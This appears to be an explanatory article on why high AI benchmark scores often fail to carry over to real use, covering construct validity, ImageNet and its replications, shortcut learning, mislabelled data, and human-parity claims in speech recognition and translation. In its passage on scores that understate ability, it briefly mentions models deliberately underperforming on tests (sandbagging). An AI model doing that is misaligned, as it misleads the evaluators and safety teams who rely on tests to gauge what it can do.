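# High AI benchmark scores that did not carry over to real-world performance

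## What a benchmark score claims, and how it can mislead

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks exist for labelling photographs, translating text, answering medical exam questions, repairing software and many other activities. AI systems have often scored at or above human level on a benchmark and then done much worse with new inputs, real users or real work. Systems also sometimes do badly on tests of things they can do.

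*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a horizontal groove in a surface gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. AI benchmarks took hold in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had for years funded work on machine translation and object recognition that came with large promises, and its staff needed a way to tell whether anything had improved. The solution, described in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), was to publish data that anyone could use to build a system, and then to score every system on data that had not been used to build it.

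### How a score comes about

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into parts, using GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems, as an example. The phenomenon is what the test is meant to measure, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is what the system has to do, which here is to read a short problem and give a short answer. The metric is the rule for counting success, here an exact match with the answer key. The grader is whatever applies that rule, and may be a program, a person or another AI model.

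The arithmetic is simple. If the grader gives answer *i* a mark gᵢ of 1 or 0, the score on *n* questions is

score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n.

Developers often print a human baseline next to a benchmark score, so that readers can compare the system with people. The baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions. Hurried online workers and specialists with plenty of time will give different baselines for the same questions, so "above human level" means little unless the reader knows which humans were tested. Only 32.4% of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline.

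Developers run benchmarks throughout a model's development because they are cheap and quick, and they advertise the results. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Buyers seem to be warier. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy jobs in the United States and found that a low score could stop a deployment but a high score did not guarantee one. Product and policy staff often built their own tests. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but the finding is plausible. When safety teams test for dangerous abilities, by contrast, a low score is the reassuring result, so the more serious error is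 a score that understates what the model can do.

### From a score to a claim about the world

A score of 92% is a fact about one set of answers. Anyone who takes it as a reason to buy a system, or to fear one, has to infer a good deal more:

1. that the system would do as well on other questions of the kind;
2. that such questions measure the ability in the benchmark's name;
3. that the ability makes for useful work once people are involved;
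4. that the useful work leads to better outcomes.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, who are philosophers of science, write the general form of an inference from benchmark scores as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with some assumptions A, and bolder inferences need more assumptions. They borrow an image from Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who compares the inferences to spans of a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to close it. Their own list has no separate inference for work with people, but it needs one wherever the result depends on what a person does with the system's answer.

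Suppose a company sells an AI system that answers tax questions. On a tax advice benchmark with 500 multiple-choice questions, the system gets 460 right, or 92%.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify expecting a system to do as well on new questions as it did on a benchmark: the test data are independent of the system, they are a random sample from the same population as the new questions, and there are enough of them. The last is easy to check. For a score of about 92% on 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of values compatible with the data at that level, runs from about 90% to 94%. If the benchmark's makers wrote 500 new questions in the same way and the system scored 85%, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. The old questions or their answers may have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination.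 Or the new questions may differ from the old in some way that nobody intended. That would be a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it is used on.

Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking questions from wherever they were easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They illustrate the problem with convenience sampling using an exam that bans calculators. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score would not predict performance with larger numbers.

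The next inference is from a model's performance on the questions to its ability. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological qualities that nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that, unlike a ruler or a scale, a benchmark for "reasoning" measures indirectly and has no agreed unit to check it against. Researchers can instead check whether its scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and not with scores on tests of something else.

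In the tax example, people who need advice send rambling letters, not multiple-choice questions, and part of the difficulty is seeing which rule applies. When experts give the system complete letters like these, it gets 66% right. If "tax advice" means answering letters, 66% is the better estimate of the ability, and 92% estimated something narrower. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps: a score of 82% does not mean that an agent has 82% of the intended capability, because nobody has established how the score converts into capability.

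Bean and colleagues' review is the best evidence on how often benchmark makers check that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, a property called construct validity. Twenty-nine experts read benchmark papers from six leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These percentages are uncertain because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without going through a conference, some of which are influential.

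Suppose members of the public now use the tax system. Some leave out facts that they don't know are important, others misread the reply, and 52% end up with the right answer. Whether the system helped depends on how many would have been right without it. Finding that out takes a randomized trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get the AI, so that the groups can be compared fairly. If 44% of the group with an ordinary search engine get the right answer, the system's contribution is 8 percentage points, which nobody could have worked out from the 92%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people did with its help. Similarly, code can pass every automatic test, but a software project's maintainers can still reject it when it is submitted as a pull request, which is a proposed change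 to the project.

Better answers may still do little to reduce mistakes on tax returns. Suppose 10% of returns contain a costly mistake without the system and 9% do with it, because the tax office's own checks already catch most errors and most returns don't depend on a hard question. Freiesleben and Zezulka add conditions for the decision to adopt a system: the scores behind it must reflect what is useful, the rule must be fair across groups, and it must do no wider harm. If the one-point gain went entirely to people who could already afford an accountant, it would be a weak case for spending public money on the system.

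Performance does not always fall at every link. A careful user can catch the system's mistakes, and the pair may then do better than either alone. Comparisons between systems also tend to carry over better than the scores themselves. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives this as one reason benchmarks have driven progress despite their faults. If a rival system had scored 80% on the original 500 questions, there is a fair chance that it would also have done worse on the letters. A buyer choosing between the two needs only their ranking to carry over, while a buyer deciding whether to use either needs the scores to carry over as well.

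### Lacking an ability and not showing it

When a system fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but the setting did not draw it out. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, computing budget or further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and results can depend heavily on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces an experiment in which the model s1 did substantially better on competition maths and PhD-level science questions when it had more computing time per answer.

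Repeated attempts are one way to distinguish tasks a model cannot solve from tasks it solves only occasionally. If a model solves a certain programming problem on 10% of its tries, a single try will usually fail, but the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Phuong and colleagues, whom Bean and colleagues hold up as an example, ran repeated trials and found that the highest scores came from outputs the models seldom produced, so the models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to on any one try. This method requires tasks where guessing doesn't help, since 20 guesses at a four-option question will nearly always include the right answer.

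A genuine success shows that a system has an ability, but a failure shows only that the ability did not appear with the prompt, tools and budget used. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do some dangerous task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for evaluation reports to document the elicitation procedure, the success criteria and the assumptions that link behaviour to risk. Elicitation can also be better in the laboratory than in the product. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the prompt, surrounding software and computing budget in a test often differ from those in the deployed version.

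Which finding matters depends on who is asking. A customer wants to know how the product will perform in ordinary use, so an ability that takes an expert three hours of prompting to bring out is worth little to them. A safety team has to consider that ability, because a determined user may spend the three hours. Some cases are hard to classify. When the tax system's users left out a crucial fact, the system had the knowledge to answer correctly but lacked the fact it needed to apply it, which a good adviser would have asked for. Whether the failure to ask counts as a missing ability depends on whether asking is part of "tax advice", which is again a question of construct validity.

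### Scores that are too high, and scores that are too low

A score overestimates a system when it suggests more ability than use shows, and underestimates it when it suggests less.

Contamination raises scores because a model can repeat an answer from its training data. Cues in the format or the data can also raise scores by letting a model find the answer without the intended skill. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray model for collapsed lungs that was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20% after researchers removed the images with drains. A weak grader accepts wrong or unusable work, and unrepresentative tasks leave out the hard or messy part of a job. In selective reporting, a developer tries several prompts or test versions and publishes the flattering result. Outsiders can rarely check the scores. Eriksson and colleagues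 cite an audit of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four supplied scripts for reproducing the results.

A benchmark score can also understate a model's ability. The answer key may be wrong, or an over-strict grader may reject a correct answer because of its wording or layout. The second problem is a real risk because 81.3% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. Scores also fall when testers fail to draw out a model's full ability (poor elicitation) or when the model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). If the key is wrong on 4% of questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 96%. A system that scores 99% has matched some of the wrong answers, which suggests it may have seen the key.

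A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out that this is not necessarily bad, since saturation of a valid test can mean that systems have solved the task. If the test has poor validity, saturation shows only that systems score well on it.

Eriksson and colleagues sort the known faults of benchmarks into nine groups, several of which have little to do with scoring. Benchmarks concentrate on text, mostly in English, and on single test runs. Companies have commercial reasons to prefer high scores to informative ones. Some tests become standard because they were released alongside a famous model, and tests miss dangers that their designers did not foresee. The review shows the range of faults but not how common they are, because Eriksson and colleagues searched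 for papers whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks.

Several faults can affect one score at once, and some may raise it while others lower it. If a test has leaked questions and a faulty answer key, the two errors could roughly cancel out. Correcting only the key would then make the score less accurate.

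## Image classifiers retested on new photographs

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, an annual competition used photographs from the collection. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran it on test photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. The program had to choose among 1,000 categories, including "cowboy boot" and about 120 breeds of dog.

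Every photograph had a single official label, even if it showed several objects, such as a desk, a screen and a coffee mug. To allow for this, the organisers let a program name five categories and counted the answer as correct if one of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong, while top-1 error allows only one guess. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the classification contest then ended because the benchmark was saturated.

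### The human error rate of 5.1%

The best-known comparison with humans is from February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94%. The published figure for people was 5.1%, and the Microsoft team described its result as the first to surpass human-level performance on the task.

The 5.1% human error rate came from one annotator. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The first annotator, who produced the 5.1% figure, practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at roughly one a minute. A second annotator practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong, often because they did not think of the right category. GoogLeNet,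 the program that won in 2014, got 5.8% of the same 258 wrong. Whether machines had reached "human level" by 2014 therefore depends on which annotator is used as the standard.

The 2015 margin was also very small. With 1,500 photographs, the 95% confidence interval around the human error rate of 5.1% runs from about 4% to a little over 6%, so a lead of 0.16 percentage points is well within the sampling error. The 4.94% came from six neural networks combined, while the best single network had an error of 5.71%. Human answers can be combined too. On the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet had an error of 4.9%. This scoring is generous to people, since nobody had to decide which annotator to believe.

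People and programs also made different kinds of errors. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the first annotator's errors to fine distinctions, mostly between animals, and another 24% to not knowing that a category existed. GoogLeNet had trouble with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and with photographs altered by colour filters. The human baseline was therefore partly a test of knowing dog breeds and remembering a long list of categories, which few people would call vision. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* still gives about 5% as the error of a trained human, without that caveat, and credits a later network, ResNet, with being the first to beat it.

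### ImageNetV2: the same recipe, new photographs

By 2019, researchers had been tuning programs against the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that the scores depended on those particular photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by following the original procedure to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures from the same period, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the pictures in grids of 48 that showed a given category. For each category, the team drew ten pictures whose selection frequencies (the share of workers who selected each picture) matched those of the original test set, for a total of 10,000.

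Every model did worse on the new photographs. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress in the competition. Sampling error on 10,000 photographs is at most about one percentage point either way, so chance cannot explain these drops.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, let D and D′ be the full populations of photographs that the two were drawn from, and let A be a model's accuracy. Then

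A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is what a model gains from years of tuning on the old photographs. The second is distribution shift, and the third is sampling error. Nobody can measure A(D), but a comparison of many models helps to separate the first two. If tuning were the cause, newer models would have kept improving on the old test while stalling on the new one. They didn't. Across models from 2012 to 2018 and one older method, the results lay close to a straight line:

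new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A model that was one point better on the old test was about 1.1 points better on the new one. Rankings hardly changed. The top model slipped to third, behind rivals it had led by a fraction of a point, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner, stayed in 64th place. A smaller replication with another image benchmark, CIFAR-10, showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence that comparisons between systems carry over better than the scores themselves. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out every kind of overfitting, because tuning that inflated all the scores equally would not change the rankings or the gaps between models.

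The remaining explanation was distribution shift, and the team found that accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on how obvious a picture had to be to be included. From the same pool of Flickr pictures, they built two more test sets using pictures that more of the workers had selected. Accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points below at 0.85, and 2.1 points above at 0.93. The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

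### How much of the drop was the test's fault

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the matching step. Recht and colleagues had estimated each picture's selection frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If every coin is flipped ten times, about ten in a pile of 10,000 fair coins will land heads every time. Those ten seem to match the trick coins, and only flipping them again would reveal that they are fair.

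Many pictures in the Flickr pool were poor, so one that got a high selection frequency from ten workers was often a mediocre picture whose frequency was too high by chance. The same frequency was more reliable for an original ImageNet picture, because those pictures had already passed a quality filter. Matching the two sets on noisy measurements therefore made the new set harder than intended. Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new, whereas the first measurement had put the new set slightly ahead. Correcting for this bias reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. They also repeated the matching with only five workers per picture, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noisier measurements make the new set harder.

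Most of the drop in accuracy came from pictures that were less clear-cut than the old ones. This weakens the claim that classifiers fail on *equivalent* photographs. It does less to support the claim that they see as well as people, because people did about as well on the harder pictures as on the old ones.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested five people, all co-authors of the paper, on both test sets. The five practised on ImageNet photographs for about two months and wrote a guide to telling similar categories apart. They then labelled 2,000 shuffled photographs, half from each test set, with one guess per photograph. Any category that was really in the picture counted as correct, so "screen" was accepted for a picture containing a screen even if the official label was "desk".

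| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| FixRes, the best network tested | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Lowest-scoring person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Highest-scoring person | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The best network, FixRes, beat two of the five people on the original photographs but lost to all five on the new ones. Each person's scores on the two sets differed by less than a point, while FixRes's score fell further, despite its training on a billion Instagram pictures. The people did best on inanimate objects, where the top scorer on each set got over 99% right, compared with 95% on the original set and 89% on the new one for the best network. All five people mislabeled only ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Measured this way, the networks of early 2015 were 3 to 9 points behind the trained people, so the claim that they had passed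 human level was about five years premature.

The study is good evidence of what people can do with effort, but its five participants were researchers with a home-made field guide, not typical members of the public. Three of them had reviewed labels for the test photographs earlier, although they took a six-month break and the two newcomers did just as well. Perhaps the new photographs were harder only for the networks because a worker glancing at a grid of 48 pictures may well skip a small or oddly posed object, while someone who spends half a minute on it will work out what it is.

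### Odd angles, bad weather and hard cases

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately changed much more than ImageNetV2, which was meant to change as little as possible. The researchers observed that people upload photographs they want to share, so chairs in online pictures tend to be upright and in sensible places. They paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph household objects at home. For each picture, software randomly picked one of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations, and an animated box on the worker's phone showed how to hold the object. The researchers discarded about half of the submissions, many of which were photographs of a screen, and kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object. On the 113 kinds that are also in ImageNet, six well-known networks scored 40 to 45 points lower in accuracy than they did on ImageNet.

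Because the settings were random, the effect of each could be measured. Between the best and worst conditions, accuracy varied by about 20 percentage points with rotation and about 15 each with background and viewpoint. Training a ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet pictures of each shared category raised its accuracy from 29% to only 50%. In a preliminary check, seven people recognised around 95% of the objects. The gap is large, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the people were answering a looser question about what was in the scene.

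Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks were built to name one object but had been tested on pictures of whole rooms with other objects in view. Classifying the object on its own removed a large part of the drop in accuracy, according to the summary in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021). The objection is fair if the question is whether a network can recognise a teapot. It matters less for someone who wants to point a phone at a kitchen counter, since that picture will not be cropped to a single object.

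ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and compression, to the original test photographs at five strengths each. Accuracy fell sharply, and ResNets were hardly more robust than AlexNet after adjusting for their higher accuracy on clean photographs. ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and other colleagues introduced the same year, consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified only about 2% correctly. This result shows that different networks fail on the same photographs, but it does not estimate how often a classifier goes wrong in ordinary use, because the photographs were chosen for being failures.

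### Shortcut learning

One reason image classifiers fail together is that they learn the same shortcuts. In shortcut learning, a system relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its data but is not the thing it was supposed to recognise. The X-ray model that detected chest drains instead of collapsed lungs had learned such a shortcut. In photographs, the usual cues are background and texture. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency* cites work in which networks could still name an object from its surroundings alone after researchers had removed it from the picture. Russakovsky and colleagues saw hints of this in the competition results. Programs were good at naming very large things, such as mosques and boathouses, but poor at locating them in the picture, so the researchers concluded that the programs were identifying them from their setting.

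In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture by making pictures in which the two disagreed. The best known has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and people call it a cat. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet about 22%. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. This network chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, and the network could learn to use shape when texture didn't help.

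Benchmarks usually take their test photographs from the same source as their training photographs, so they don't reveal when a classifier relies on a shortcut. If cows appear on grass in both sets, a network that detects grass instead of cows will still score well. Its score will drop on photographs from elsewhere. Some medical imaging models failed outside their test data for the same reason.

### Wrong labels

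Some of the answers marked as classifier errors were correct. Stock and Cissé (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed online workers the photographs that a ResNet-101 had got wrong, together with the model's five guesses. When they counted the guesses that workers accepted as correct, the model's top-5 error fell from 6.44% to 1.94%. Workers who can't tell snake species apart will accept some wrong answers, so the true error rate is probably higher than 1.94%.

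Estimates of how many labels are wrong have risen as people have checked more carefully. Russakovsky and colleagues found about five bad labels in 1,500 photographs, or 0.3%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators check the 50,000 photographs that most researchers use for testing, with suggestions from AI models, and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They traced one photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and established that the snake was a sidewinder.

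Photographs with several valid labels also help explain the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that nearly half of the pictures in ImageNetV2 had two or more valid labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such pictures being more common there than in the original set. They can't account for all of it, because Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label and still found that networks lost 5 to 8 points.

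Bad labels can also inflate a classifier's score. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the same photographs and found that the latest models had improved much less on these than on the old ones. Some of their progress had apparently come from learning patterns in ImageNet's labelling, such as which of several objects the label tends to name. Recht and colleagues could not have detected this because they had copied the labelling procedure, so a network that had learned its patterns would have benefited on both test sets.

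### What larger models changed

The biggest of these gaps narrowed after 2020, when developers began training on pictures and captions from the web. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million such pairs without using ImageNet's training labels. Its developers compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

| | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
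| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

CLIP and a network trained only on ImageNet had identical benchmark scores but were 40 points apart on ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles. This means the straight-line relationship Recht and colleagues found between scores on the old and new test sets holds among models trained in similar ways, so a buyer comparing different kinds of models can't count on it. The most likely explanation for CLIP's advantage is that its training images were more varied. Its 400 million web pictures include many chairs lying on their sides, so ObjectNet differed less from CLIP's training data than from ImageNet.

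General-purpose chatbots that can read images score lower than specialised classifiers on ImageNet, but much of the gap comes from the test's labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the photographs in 625 of the categories and scored 13 models on both sets of labels. On the old labels, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, got 90.1% and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 76.4%. On the new ones, EVA-02 got 90.0% and GPT-4o got 82.4%, which nearly halved the gap. GPT-4o did better than EVA-02 on photographs that had one correct label and had originally been mislabelled, getting 38.3% right compared with 26.8%. The team used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, only because technical problems kept them from testing GPT-5 reliably, so current models may do considerably better.

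The method used to grade a chatbot's answers can affect its score more than the labels do. Kisel and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, the full list of 1,000 categories and counted any answer not on the list as wrong. It scored 43.4% on the old labels. When they let it name the object in its own words and matched its answer to the nearest category, the model scored 62.0%.

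## Claims of human parity in speech, translation and reading, re-examined

The human error rate that image classifiers had to beat on ImageNet came from one annotator. Between 2016 and 2020, developers reported that AI systems had also reached "human parity" in transcribing telephone calls, translating news and answering questions about a passage. Critics objected mostly to the human side of the comparison, which relied on hurried workers, small samples, or judges who saw one sentence at a time.

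### Telephone conversations

Speech researchers score a transcript by its word error rate. They line it up with a reference transcript, count the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), and divide by the number of words in the reference (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a caller says the eight words "I was going to call you on Friday", and a program writes "was going to call to you on Sunday". The program has dropped "I", added "to" and replaced "Friday", so its word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Dropping "I" counts as much as getting the day wrong, although only the wrong day would make someone miss an appointment.

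*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) tested Microsoft's system on phone calls from a 2000 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. The evaluation had two parts: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. Each part has about 21,000 words, so the system made roughly 20 fewer errors than the transcribers on Switchboard.

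Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced it to a "personal communication". To get a better figure, they added the test calls, without comment, to a batch of recordings that a commercial vendor was transcribing for Microsoft that week. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it. Xiong and colleagues said the result measured the error rate of trained professionals doing routine commercial work. They also cited earlier results on a similar set of calls, where extremely careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. A system with a 5.8% error rate could therefore be well ahead of quick transcribers but clearly behind careful ones.

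IBM's researchers thought 5.9% seemed high for a human error rate, so they measured it again. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues hired three people to transcribe the same calls and had a senior transcriber check their work. The three listened to each recording three or four times and took 12 to 14 minutes to transcribe each minute of audio.

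| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |

On Switchboard, IBM's three transcribers were ahead of the speech recognition system by a few tenths of a percentage point at most. On CallHome they were far ahead, and even the weakest of them had an error rate of only 8.7% before anyone checked the work. Much of the difference between IBM's transcribers and Microsoft's vendor came from omitted words. The vendor omitted the word "I" 73 times on CallHome, while IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that pressure to work fast might explain such omissions.

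Microsoft's baseline suits a company that wants to replace its transcription vendor, because it measures the service the company already pays for, but it is too low to support a claim about how well people can understand a phone call.

Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. A system could do well partly because it had been trained on the same voices. The training calls were also mostly between strangers, like those in Switchboard, which helps explain why both companies' systems did so much worse on CallHome. Microsoft's follow-up, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), acknowledges IBM's lower human error rates and does not treat human performance on the task as fixed. Systems kept improving, and the references in *Toward Zero Oracle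 Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) include a paper with "Super-Human Performance" in its title.

Neither company's test measured how well speech recognition works for different groups of speakers. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) ran products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers (Digital Watch, *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*). The products got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples and in fewer than 2% of the white speakers' samples (Stanford Engineering, *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*).

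The gap was just as large when the researchers compared identical phrases, so the products had more trouble with pronunciation than with vocabulary or grammar. Because the recordings were matched for age and gender, the comparison between the two groups is fairly strong evidence. The comparison with Switchboard is looser, because commercial products differ from research systems and interviews differ from phone calls. Still, even the white speakers' error rate was more than three times the 5.8% that Microsoft had announced. These products are now at least six years old, so the figures don't show how large the gap is today.

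Some indirect evidence from 2025 suggests that ordinary recorded speech still causes problems for speech recognition. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest between translation systems, and its 2025 test included YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds. The organisers supplied transcripts from Whisper, an open speech recognition model. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clips were the hardest material to translate, probably because of errors in the transcripts. In Estonian, the best system scored 71 out of 100 on the clips and 83 on news articles.

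### Chinese news in English

Microsoft claimed human parity in translation in March 2018, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018). The paper used 2,001 sentences from WMT's 2017 contest. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a professional human translation averaged 68.5.

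Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. This is a weak standard, because a study with few or noisy ratings will often miss a real difference. Their study was large for the field, with at least 1,827 ratings per system in the main comparison, but those ratings came from three rounds of rating the same sample of sentences. The researchers also tested three other samples, with about a third as many ratings each. The human translation scored higher than Microsoft's systems on all three, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, although none of these differences was significant on its own.

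The choice of human translation mattered even more. WMT had published its own human translation of the test, which Hassan and colleagues knew contained errors, so they commissioned a new one and had the workers rate both. WMT's version averaged 62.1. Microsoft could have used it as the baseline and announced a system seven points better than people.

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft cautioned that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors and that the result might not extend to other languages or kinds of text. When they checked 500 of the system's sentences, they found wrong words in 7.6% and missing words in 5.5%. They released all the translations and ratings, and within months two other groups used them to re-examine the claim.

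Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that single sentences hid the system's mistakes. They hired professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience and showed them the human and machine translations side by side, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as whole articles. Four judges compared the translations with the Chinese for accuracy. Another four saw only the English and chose the version that read better. Leaving out ties, the judges chose as follows:

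| | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

The first row agrees with Microsoft's result, since a difference of 86 to 103 could easily be chance. The other three rows show a significant preference for the human translation. One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" each time. The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent, and a judge who saw only one of those sentences might not notice anything wrong.

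The judges often disagreed with one another, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32, which is a reason for caution about the results. A weaker reason is that Läubli and colleagues expected the human translations to be better and designed their test to make differences easier to see. That does not explain why the results changed between sentences and articles, because the same kind of judge made the same kind of choice in both.

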